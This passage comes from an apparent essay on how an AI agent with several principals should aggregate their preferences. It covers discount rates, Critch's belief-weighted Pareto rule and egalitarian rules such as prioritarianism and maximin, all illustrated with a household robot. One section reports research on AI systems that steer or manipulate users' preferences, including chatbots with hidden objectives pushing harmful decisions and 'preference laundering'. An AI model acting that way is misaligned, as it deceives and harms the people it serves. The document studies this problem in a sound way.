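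Pitis notes that an eta just below 1 gives the first decision-maker almost everything while still letting the robot eventually move to the new pattern. At 0.98, the first decision-maker loses only 0.002, but the later one gains almost nothing compared with full time consistency, because the robot takes another 41 days to act on preferences that have already changed. The best possible value on that day is 3.31. An eta of 0.9 looks like a fairer compromise, though the first decision-maker loses about 3 per cent. The right eta will depend on how fast preferences change, which a designer would have to guess in advance.

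### One discount rate for everyone

The principals' relative influence stays constant if the agent applies the same discount factor to all of them. Somebody has to choose that factor, and the choice will overrule at least some of the principals. Hayashi and Lombardi justify this by weakening the Pareto condition. Under their *consensus Pareto*, the agent has to follow a unanimous preference only if the preferred plan is better for each person at every member's discount factor. If Alice's original factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9, the plan would have to be better for each of them at both 0.5 and 0.9. Hayashi and Lombardi prove that a time-consistent society with fixed preferences must then use the discount factor of one of its members. If the rule for choosing the factor also treats members alike and responds smoothly to changes in their factors, it must be a generalised median, a family of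 rules that includes the median, the highest and the lowest.

Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, justify the geometric average instead, which is about 0.67 for 0.5 and 0.9. Their argument covers single rewards at known dates. For streams of rewards, as we saw, using an average can go against a unanimous preference.

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, weaken the Pareto condition in another way, by requiring the planner to follow a preference only if every individual in every generation shares it. Suppose everybody discounts at 0.9. The first generation, with a weight of 1, values the second period's consumption at 0.9. If the planner's discount factor is 0.95, the second generation needs a weight of 0.05 to make up the difference. If the planner's factor were 0.8, the second generation would need a weight of −0.1, and the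 planner would be counting its wishes against it. The planner must therefore be more patient than the people it serves. Feng and Ke show that when people also differ in their tastes and the time horizon is long, the planner must be more patient than the most patient of them.

For Alice and Bob, this means a discount factor above 0.9, provided we count their later selves as separate people. At 0.95, playing for ever is worth 10 to Alice and working for ever is worth 6 to Bob. With equal weights the robot therefore plays for ever, and Bob, the more patient of the two, gets nothing. This plan had the lowest total of the four when we used each person's own discount factor. A single rate stops influence from drifting, but it also changes how much each person's stream of utility is worth, so the designer has to choose the weights again.

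Some philosophers and economists hold that the rate of *pure time preference* should be zero. This is the rate at which one discounts a benefit merely because it comes later, not because it might never come or because its recipients will be richer. The choice of rate has large practical effects. Feng and Ke recount that Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used a rate near zero and called for strong and immediate action, while William Nordhaus replied that this conclusion does not hold at a market rate.

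The case for a zero discount rate is that when people are born seems no better a reason to discount their suffering than where they are born. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, one person's suffering today outweighs the same suffering for two people a century from now, or for 20,000 people in a thousand years.

One argument against zero pure time preference is that it would require too much sacrifice in the present. If the future has no end and every period counts equally, any permanent gain, however small, outweighs any temporary sacrifice. Hayashi and Lombardi report that Kenneth Arrow accepted discounting because, given other standard assumptions, not discounting leads to a logical inconsistency. They also cite later work that makes two further assumptions and removes the inconsistency by discounting for the risk of extinction. Discounting for such a risk is compatible with zero pure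 time preference. For example, a robot with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down for good each day can discount by a factor of 0.99 per day while giving equal weight to every day on which it works.

The other main objection is that a democratic government, or an agent with principals, should act on people's actual preferences. This objection is stronger when the preferences concern their own lives. If Alice would rather have her play now, a robot that treats her as perfectly patient overrides a choice that mainly affects her. But when the Avaricious citizens discount their descendants, they are deciding how much other people count. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* rejects this division, arguing that the discount rates within and between generations must be the same to avoid strongly counterintuitive results, and that both could plausibly be zero. I would still separate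 the two cases, because Alice's consent can justify harm to her own future but not to somebody else's.

Disagreement about the discount rate might also shrink by itself. According to Chambers and colleagues, Antony Millner has shown that people who allow for a small chance that they are wrong about their own rate come to agree about the long run. In a related paper, Millner argues that policymakers who disagree about social preferences must agree on the discounting parameters to avoid imposing their opinions on others.

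### When the agent can change what people want

An agent that works with people for years can change their preferences, and its objective may reward it for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The user initially hates the idea, so the first step scores −100. Once converted, the user enjoys the material, and each further step scores +100. If the system scores each step by the user's preferences at that step, the total score for converting the user is positive from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences: if the second set allows a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

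Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) note in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, which gives an agent with several principals a further incentive to change their preferences. Suppose the household robot could persuade Alice to like plan Z, with its extra gardening, as much as she now likes X. The sum for Z would rise from 9.5 to 16.5, above X's current 13. The robot could also increase the sum by changing discount factors. Raising Alice's factor from 0.5 to 0.9 would make a constant daily reward worth five times as much to her, even though she would receive nothing more.

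Chatbots can already influence people in this way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chat agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when they weren't told which tactics to use. Those agents were given a harmful goal from the start, so the experiment is evidence that chatbots can manipulate users, but not that they have the incentive Carroll and colleagues describe. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards its own commercial or political ends while appearing to serve their wishes.

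Full time consistency holds the agent to the preferences people had at the start. This removes the direct reward for changing those preferences, but Carroll and colleagues show that it has two other problems. First, if the user was a conspiracy theorist when the agent learned their preferences, the agent will keep them one, and will convert them again if they drift away. Second, the agent may still change people by giving them what they first wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that follows his first preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though each step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

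Shortening the agent's planning horizon only partly helps. It rules out slow persuasion campaigns, but it also makes the agent ignore long-term harms, which is why a short-sighted recommender system may favour clickbait. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under their own proposal, the agent may act only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This gives each possible later self a veto, including the conspiracy theorist, so in that example the agent can only do nothing.

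Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that an agent could avoid influencing preferences. They cite evidence that people often form preferences as they choose, and that how a question is asked can change the answer. They therefore want designers to govern how preferences develop, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and the changes stay within limits that guard against manipulation. In Alice's case, it is unclear whether her reflection before or after the change should count. If the robot has taught her to love the garden, she may sincerely endorse the change, though she might have objected to it when she bought the robot for her workshop.

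## What if the principals disagree about the facts?

So far, Alice and Bob have disagreed only about what they want and how soon they want it. Critch asks what changes when they also hold different beliefs about what will happen. In his example, the robot is about to see a cake, which it can give to Alice, give to Bob or split equally between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares about its colour. But Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot's sensors will show a red cake and a 10 per cent chance of a green one, while Bob thinks the reverse.

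The robot could halve the cake whatever it sees, which gives each of them 20. It could also settle a bet between them by giving the whole cake to Alice if the reading is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

| Plan | Alice, by her own beliefs | Bob, by his own beliefs | Total, if both used the same probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the cake | 20 | 20 | **40** |
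| Settle the bet | **27** | **27** | 30 |

(The last column is the same for any shared probabilities, because under the bet exactly one person gets a whole cake.)

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out the bet, because once it has seen the colour, the colour doesn't affect anyone's utility. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot compares 30r for giving her the cake, 30(1 − r) for giving it to him and 20 for halving it. It gives Bob the cake if r is below 1/3, halves it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3. The robot could let the colour break the ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3, but Alice would still never get more than half at 1/3, and Bob would never get more than half at 2/3. So no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

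### How the weights follow the predictions

Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal, with each principal judging it by his or her own beliefs, if and only if it follows a certain formula for some pair of starting weights. At every step, the robot must choose the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(o | a) × E_A[U_A | o, a, action] + w_B × P_B(o | a) × E_B[U_B | o, a, action]

Here o stands for everything the robot has observed so far and a for the actions it has already taken. P_A(o | a) is the probability of those observations given those actions, under Alice's original beliefs. E_A[U_A | o, a, action] is her expected utility if the robot takes the action, under her beliefs after updating on the observations. The terms for Bob work the same way. The expected utilities depend on what the robot will do later, so one solves the problem backwards from the last step.

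The robot uses Alice's beliefs to judge how well an action serves Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge how well it serves Bob. After each new observation, the robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to that observation, so weight moves towards the better forecaster.

With starting weights of 0.5 each, a red reading changes the weights to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 10 and giving it to Bob scores 1.5, so the robot settles the bet in Alice's favour. It would do the same if Alice's starting weight were anywhere between about 0.18 and 0.82. But if each were only 60 per cent sure of the colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and a robot with equal starting weights would halve the cake.

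The proof starts from the geometric fact that every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. Critch observes that a single planner would maximise the same sum in an imaginary world where a hidden coin, weighted w_A to w_B, determines at the start whether Alice or Bob has the true picture of the world, and only that person's utility counts. As observations come in, the planner revises its probabilities for the coin by Bayes' rule. The revised probability that the coin favoured Alice is proportional to w_A × P_A(o | a), which is her new weight.

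As with different discount factors, the weights shift because the agent keeps to the sum it adopted on the first day. If the principals differ in both patience and beliefs, the agent multiplies each principal's weight at every step by their discount factor and by the probability they gave to the latest observation. If the principals share all their beliefs and are equally patient, these factors cancel out and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

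Small disagreements can shift the weights a lot over time. Suppose Alice thinks it rains on 60 per cent of days and Bob thinks 40 per cent. After ten days, seven of them wet, Alice's share of the weight has grown from 50 to about 84 per cent. Neither of them objects to this rule at the start, because each expects to gain from it.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree, so Alice and Bob must have started from different ones. If Bob is confident only because he has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should revise her beliefs before she bets. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

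### A test on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind in FrozenLake, a standard test environment where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20 per cent chance of taking the agent to the wrong square. They computed a policy with an approximate planning method that used 331 sample belief states, then ran it in each principal's version of the world.

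In the world where moves never fail, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. The second principal would have assigned such a run a probability of 0.8^8, or about 0.17, and the first a probability of 1, so the first principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero and the agent went to goal 2. If the first principal had allowed even a 1 per cent chance of failure, their weight would have fallen by a factor of 20 relative to the second's, and later observations could have restored it.

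Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward as the agent progressed, by running 100 simulations from each point on the two paths in that principal's version of the world. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame nine, then fell sharply. The first principal's expected reward collapsed as soon as the agent slipped. Desai and colleagues warn that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment used simulated principals and one path in each world, so it illustrates the theorem but can't show whether real people would accept such an agent.

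### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong about the cake. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that this kind of agreement has no normative force. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. The other values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

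He argues that someone who judges on other people's behalf needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer has to rely on the people's own reasons, which here are their probabilities and utilities, and these conflict. The unanimous preference therefore leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Each therefore expects to gain at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel. But one will gain 1 and the other will lose 5, so their expected utilities add up to −4 under any shared beliefs about who will win.

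Mongin had also proved in 1995 that the full Pareto condition is hard to combine with ordinary rationality, which requires the agent, like each principal, to have one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the principals differ in both, then under some technical conditions an agent can satisfy the weak Pareto condition only by copying one principal's probabilities or utilities, and no agent can satisfy the strong condition. Critch's robot avoids this result because it has no single utility function over who gets the cake. It values cake for Alice more when the cake is red, although Alice doesn't care about the colour.

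Recent work has extended the impossibility to people who are unsure of their own probabilities. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies a model in which each person considers some probabilities more plausible than others. He proves that a planner who follows the full Pareto condition must ignore somebody unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible. Even a slight difference between people's most plausible beliefs forces the planner to ignore somebody.

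Sharing the same imprecise beliefs does not prevent spurious agreement either. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians who both put the chance of an event between 20 and 80 per cent. A reform would give the first a utility of 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the reverse for the second. The status quo gives both 0. Neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, because the first would expect to gain 10 if the chance were 80 per cent, and the second would expect to gain 10 if it were 20 per cent. But if the same probability is used for both, their expected utilities from the reform add up to −40, whatever that probability is.

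### Combining beliefs separately from wishes

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by narrowing the Pareto condition. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, if every principal is indifferent between two plans and the principals agree on the probability of every outcome of both, the agent must be indifferent too. The condition doesn't apply to the duel or the cake bet. They stress that they object to society justifying the duel by the duellists' agreement, not to the duel itself.

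This weaker condition still constrains both the agent's utility function and its beliefs. When everyone agrees on the probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies, so the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the principals'. To see how the condition constrains beliefs, suppose every principal gives some event a probability of one half. Each of them is then indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. The agent must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues build on this to prove that the agent's probabilities must be a weighted sum of the principals' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

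Unlike Critch's rule, this one lets the weights on beliefs differ from the weights on utilities. Suppose the robot starts with the plain average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs, a 50 per cent chance of red, and updates by Bayes' rule. A red reading raises the weight on Alice's beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9, as in Critch's formula. But it doesn't change the weights on their utilities, so the robot trusts Alice's forecasts more and still splits the cake equally.

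The restricted condition may discard too much agreement, since people with different beliefs can have good reasons to trade. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, would count a unanimous preference whenever a single set of probabilities, shared by everybody, could justify it. In their example, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90 per cent chance of success, and an investor gives it 30 per cent. He puts up $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. He expects to gain at any probability above one in six, and she risks none of her own money, so they could agree on the odds and both still want the deal. The cake bet fails this test because Alice prefers it to half a cake only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The test doesn't rank every pair of plans, so an agent would still need another rule for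 most of its decisions.

Averaging beliefs also has problems. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. If 1 per cent are white, and two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, what is the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even? Anyone who drew a white ball will answer 1 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white ball. If both answer 1 per cent, the average is also 1 per cent. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

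Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, note that the restricted Pareto condition has the same weakness, since people may agree on a probability only because each lacks the other's information. They also point out that averaging doesn't fit well with learning. Suppose the robot gets a clue that is twice as likely if the cake is red. It puts the chance of red at 67 per cent if it averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs and then updates, but at 56 per cent if Alice and Bob update first and it then averages. A geometric average, which Dietrich proposed in 2021, gives 67 per cent in either order.

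Pivato and Tchouante conclude that one theorem should not settle both the question of evidence, what the agent believes, and the ethical question of how it weighs people's wishes. Their own Pareto condition relies on gambles whose probabilities are nearly agreed on even by people with very different beliefs. For example, people who disagree about a physical quantity will usually still give each possible value of a distant decimal digit a probability close to one in ten. Unanimous preferences about such gambles are enough to derive a weighted sum of utilities without determining the agent's beliefs. Harsanyi's case for the sum can therefore still hold when people disagree about the facts, provided that the agent ignores unanimous preferences that depend on the disagreement.

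### When the agent knows more than its principals

Pitis makes the practical objection that settling the principals' bets is socially suboptimal if the agent has better information than they do. Suppose the robot already knows that the cake is red. Bob still expects 27 from the bet, but the robot knows that he will get nothing. A robot that served Bob would tell him so, and he would then refuse the bet. Pitis recommends trying to unify the principals' beliefs. He also mentions the alternative of judging everybody's utility by the agent's own probabilities.

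The objection is stronger when a false belief would harm the person who holds it. Suppose Bob wants healthy roses and is certain that salt will protect them, while the robot knows that salt will kill them. Critch's rule judges the plan by Bob's beliefs, so the robot salts the flower bed. Using the robot's beliefs would save the roses, but it would require Bob to trust the robot's judgement over his own. In other cases, the robot might be wrong.

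An agent can correct false beliefs only if it can tell them apart from wishes, and current methods often mix the two. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) assumes that everyone shares one model of how the world works and includes any "subjective beliefs" in each person's reward function. An agent that combines these reward functions may combine people's mistakes along with their values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines people who train an AI system by comparing its behaviours. Their choices depend partly on what they believe the system can do, and mistaken beliefs can lead to worse policies.

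### What the principals would sign

One reply to these objections draws on Critch's point that nobody will build a shared robot unless it attracts every party. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get a separate robot, and each expects 22 from it. Both would refuse a shared robot that always halves the cake, since each would get only 20, but both would accept one that settles the bet. Mongin's argument concerns what an observer should think, so it does not undermine Critch's theorem when the theorem is read as a prediction about what free parties will sign.

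The prediction assumes that the principals report their beliefs honestly, and Critch acknowledges that they may have reasons not to. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. The robot still gives her the whole cake if the reading is red, but it now halves the cake if the reading is green. Under her real beliefs, she expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18. If Bob tells the same lie, the robot always halves the cake and each gets 20. Each does better by lying, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither lied.

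The principals must also be willing to keep to the agreement after one of them has lost the bet. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, expect that making bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, but only if they are. Alice or Bob could probably accept losing the cake, but a nation that has lost its influence over a powerful AI system has far more reason to break the agreement. A weaker bet might be safer. If the robot tosses a coin after the reading to decide whether to settle the bet or halve the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 23.5 when they sign, which is still more than 22. Between the reading and the toss, the loser expects 10, and so has some reason to keep to the agreement.

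## What would an egalitarian rule change?

A principal can lose faith in a shared agent even if they have never lost a bet. Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that has one free afternoon a week, which is worth 3 to Alice if it does her work and 2 to Bob if it does his. If the robot maximises the sum of their utilities with equal weights, it spends every free afternoon on Alice's work. After ten weeks, she has gained 30 and Bob has gained nothing. This schedule gives the highest possible total, but Bob can fairly complain that he loses every time.

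Egalitarian rules answer him by giving a benefit more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off. Maximin and leximin give the worst-off person absolute priority. Prioritarianism gives the worse off some priority, but not absolute priority. It ranks plans by

g(U_1) + g(U_2) + … + g(U_n)

where g is increasing and strictly concave, meaning that it keeps rising but less and less steeply. The square root is one example. Raising Bob from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the sum of square roots, while raising Alice from 11 to 12 adds only 0.15. If the robot applies this rule to the totals after ten weeks, Alice gets six afternoons and Bob gets four. Under maximin, Alice gets four and Bob gets six, so each of them gains 12.

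### From the sum to maximin

One formula covers the whole range of these rules. For positive utilities and a number p no greater than 1, rank plans by

(U_1^p + U_2^p + … + U_n^p) / p

When p is 1, this is the plain sum. As p approaches 0, the ranking approaches that of the Nash product, because (U^p − 1)/p approaches the logarithm of U, and adding the logarithms of utilities ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the utilities. When p is a large negative number, the lowest utility dominates and the ranking approaches leximin. Pitis mentions theorems, based on axioms from the economist Gérard Debreu, that derive a family of power functions like this one from six conditions.

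The table converts each plan's score into the level of utility that would be just as good if both people had it.

| p | X (12 and 1) | Y (7 and 4) | Z (5 and 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | **6.50** | 5.50 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 4.98 | **5.40** | 4.75 |
| 0 (Nash product) | 3.46 | **5.29** | 4.74 |
| −1 | 1.85 | **5.09** | 4.74 |
| −5 | 1.15 | 4.54 | **4.71** |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | **4.5** |

X wins when p is above about 0.64, Z wins when it is below about −3.3, and Y wins in between. A designer who wants to give the worse off some priority, but is unsure how much, therefore has good reason to choose Y.

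The zero of the scale matters too. If we add 100 to both people's utilities, every row of the table except maximin selects X. The gap between Alice and Bob is unchanged, but it is now small compared with what each of them has. So the choice can depend on whether the scales measure what people gain from the robot or how well their lives are going. If Bob's life is much better than Alice's, a rule based only on gains from the robot may favour the wrong person.

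The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) compares these rules by three conditions. First, moving a unit of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one should be an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions. Second, the well-being of people a choice doesn't affect should not influence the choice. Third, very small changes in well-being should not overturn a clear ranking. The plain sum fails the first condition and leximin fails the third. Among rules that respect strong Pareto and treat people alike, only prioritarian ones meet all three.

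Another egalitarian rule gives fixed weights to positions, such as 3 for the worst-off person, 2 for the next and 1 for the best-off. It fails the condition about unaffected people. Suppose one outcome gives two people 50 and 100, and another gives them 54 and 90. If a third person has 70 in both outcomes, the second outcome wins by 392 to 390. If the third person has 10 in both, the first wins by 230 to 228. An agent using this rule in a company might have to find out how well everyone is doing before settling a dispute between two employees.

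### Rawls's reasons and Harsanyi's reply

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up utilities treats a group as if it were one person. Alice can sensibly accept a dull morning for a better afternoon because she will enjoy the afternoon herself. But if the robot follows X instead of Y, Alice gains 5, Bob loses 3, and nobody experiences the net gain of 2. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. Rawls also thought that giving up Bob's interests because Alice would gain more violates Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means.

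In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) called this a forced reading of Kant. He argued that using people merely as means is using their bodies or abilities for others' benefit without proper concern for them, which is different from denying them something they had no prior right to. He added that if putting Alice's great need before Bob's small one wrongs Bob, doing the reverse must wrong Alice even more. The point about prior rights doesn't fit our case well, since Bob owns half the robot, but the argument about great and small needs still applies.

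Rawls's other argument starts from the original position, his name for the choice behind the veil of ignorance. He thought people there would judge each set of rules by its worst position, partly because they could more easily justify this choice to others, including their descendants. Harsanyi answered with a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York, where the chooser lives, and an excellent job that requires a flight to Chicago. Because the plane might crash, maximin rules out the Chicago job, however small the risk and however much better the job. Harsanyi also replied that descendants who were not the worst off could complain that their ancestor had given the worst position too much weight.

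Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, and that neither simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's version of the original position is meant to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. If Moehler is right, the Chicago example shows that maximin is a poor rule for one person's gambles, but not that it is a poor rule for dividing benefits among several people.

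### The principal who is hardest to please

Harsanyi also gave examples about dividing benefits. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under maximin, the doctor gives the drug to the second patient, who is worse off either way. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi responded that a country allocating scarce medical care faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and he asked at what number of people the moral principles were supposed to change. His reply is convincing, but even on Rawls's account, maximin would not apply to a household robot, because it is a principle for institutions.

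With many principals, absolute priority can let one person control the agent. Suppose one employee of a company has a utility of 1 and the others have 2. The company's assistant can raise the first employee to 1.1 or all the others to 3. Under leximin, it chooses the first option however many colleagues there are. With p at −5, the gains of 14 colleagues are enough to outweigh the first employee's, and with p at −1, one colleague's gain is enough. So the objection is decisive against leximin but much weaker against moderate priority.

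Maximin also rewards people for understating their utilities. If Alice divides her reported utilities by 10, she appears to get 1.2 from X, 0.7 from Y and 0.5 from Z. The lowest reported utility is now 1 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.5 for Z, so the robot follows X, her favourite. Bob can respond by understating his own utilities, and the two can keep lowering their reports, just as they could keep raising them if the robot maximised the sum.

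### Equality or priority?

*Equality and Priority* (Parfit 1997) starts from a case by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family can move to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where a disabled child could get special treatment. Parfit's figures for well-being, which he did not intend to be precise, are 25 for the healthy child and 9 for the disabled child in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. The sum is higher in the suburb, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child. On these figures, that judgement requires giving quite strong priority to the worse off. Even the Nash product is higher in the suburb, at 225 to 200, and the city comes out better only if p is below about −0.9.

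One could choose the city because inequality is bad in itself, or because benefits matter more to people who are badly off. Parfit compares the second view to breathing at high altitude. People higher up find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On that view, the disabled child's claim would be just as strong if there were no healthier sibling.

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. Blinding everyone who can see would make people more equal, and Parfit thinks many of us will find it absurd or monstrous to call this good in any way. This is the levelling-down objection. The usual reply is that the harm always outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) later answered that a theory can still be wrong about what counts as a gain. Others, including Larry Temkin, whom Parfit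 quotes, accept the implication. Temkin believes that a world where only some are blind is in one respect worse than one where everyone is, but he does not want to blind anybody. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that the objection is less damaging than many have thought.

Whether equality has value in itself makes little difference to what an agent does. Prioritarian rules and leximin never choose a plan that makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. Maximin may be indifferent to such a loss, which is a good reason to use leximin instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a theorem by which every prioritarian ranking can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, so designers who disagree about the value of equality could still build the same robot.

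### What happens to Harsanyi's premises

As with maximin, which premise a prioritarian rule violates depends on how it handles chance. The *ex ante* version takes the square root of each person's expected utility. It violates the independence axiom because it ranks Diamond's coin toss above naming a winner outright.

The *ex post* version takes the square roots of the utilities in each outcome and then averages. It keeps the expected-utility axioms for the agent but breaks Pareto indifference. Suppose a choice affects only Bob, who can have a utility of 4 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 7. Bob is indifferent, but the robot refuses the gamble because the square root of 4 is 2, while the roots of 1 and 7 average 1.82. It would still refuse if the 7 were an 8, even though Bob would then prefer the gamble. *Matthew D. Adler*, a book review by Alex Voorhoeve, describes Adler's case for using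 the ex post version to judge large-scale public policies. This version may suit a government choosing for millions of people, but it is harder to defend when the robot overrides Bob on a matter that concerns only him.

No utility function can represent leximin over a continuous range of outcomes, so an agent that follows it can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

One can also favour the worse off and keep all of Harsanyi's premises. As we saw, adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities can itself amount to prioritarianism about welfare. The prioritarian then gives up only the assumption that a person's risky prospects should be judged by expected welfare.

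### Does the sum already favour the worse off?

Many defenders of the sum think it is egalitarian enough, because an extra hour of the robot's time matters less to someone who already has many (diminishing marginal utility). If Alice and Bob each get a utility of √h from h hours, the sum is highest when they share the hours equally. Harsanyi thought Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would usually recommend much the same things. He accepted maximin as an approximation in studies of income tax, since it requires less detailed comparison of people's utilities.

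Diminishing marginal utility describes how much a person benefits from extra resources, whereas priority concerns how much weight that benefit gets. Parfit defines his units so that each is an equal benefit, whoever gets it. In *Priority and Time* (1997), Dennis McKerlie likewise treats priority as something that diminishing marginal utility cannot explain.

The two rules give different results when one person benefits less from the same resources. Suppose a bad back halves what Bob gets from the robot's help, so that h hours are worth 0.5 × √h to him. With ten hours to divide, maximising the sum gives Alice eight and Bob two, for utilities of 2.83 and 0.71. Maximin gives Alice two and Bob eight, for a utility of 1.41 each. An equal split would already leave Bob worse off than Alice, and maximising the sum widens the gap.

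A designer could also give the worse off more priority than intended by counting it twice. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are already square roots of their welfare, taking the square root again gives the fourth root of welfare. Rawls objected to using such utilities because he thought they mainly express attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied that they show how much things matter to people. For example, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about the prize as about the $5. The sum gives no extra priority to the worse off if Harsanyi is right, but it may give some if Rawls is right, with the amount depending on how cautious each person is.

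### Moments, remaining futures and whole lives

An egalitarian rule may not help Bob if the robot applies it to each week separately. The square-root rule still gives Alice every afternoon, because √3 is greater than √2. Leximin does too, because whoever loses gets 0 in either case and Alice's 3 is greater than Bob's 2. The designer also has to choose the period over which to compare people.

Suppose the robot will last two more years, and that Alice has already gained 4 from it and Bob nothing. The table lists three plans for the remaining years, and its last three columns show what maximin would compare.

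| Plan | Alice, each year | Bob, each year | Lowest single year | Lower remaining total | Lower total including the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | **2** | 4 | 4 |
| Take turns | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0 | **5** | 5 |
| Repay Bob | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1 | 2 | **6** |

A robot following maximin chooses sharing if it compares the principals' utilities at each moment, taking turns if it compares their remaining futures, and repaying Bob if it compares their whole lives (counting only what the robot has contributed).

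The argument for comparing whole lives is that a good year can make up for a bad one in the same person's life. Adler therefore measures lifetime well-being in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*. The story of Ada and Bertha also supports this view, because a planner who equalises only their remaining futures takes savings from thrifty Bertha, while one who compares whole lives counts what Ada has already enjoyed.

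But the whole-life view can accept great inequality at any given time. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One schedule sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 a month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, but the second schedule may seem fairer, so the paper distinguishes fairness at the end from fairness at regular intervals. However, early doses may prevent more illness. If so, country A benefits more under the first schedule, and someone who compares final benefits could object to it too.

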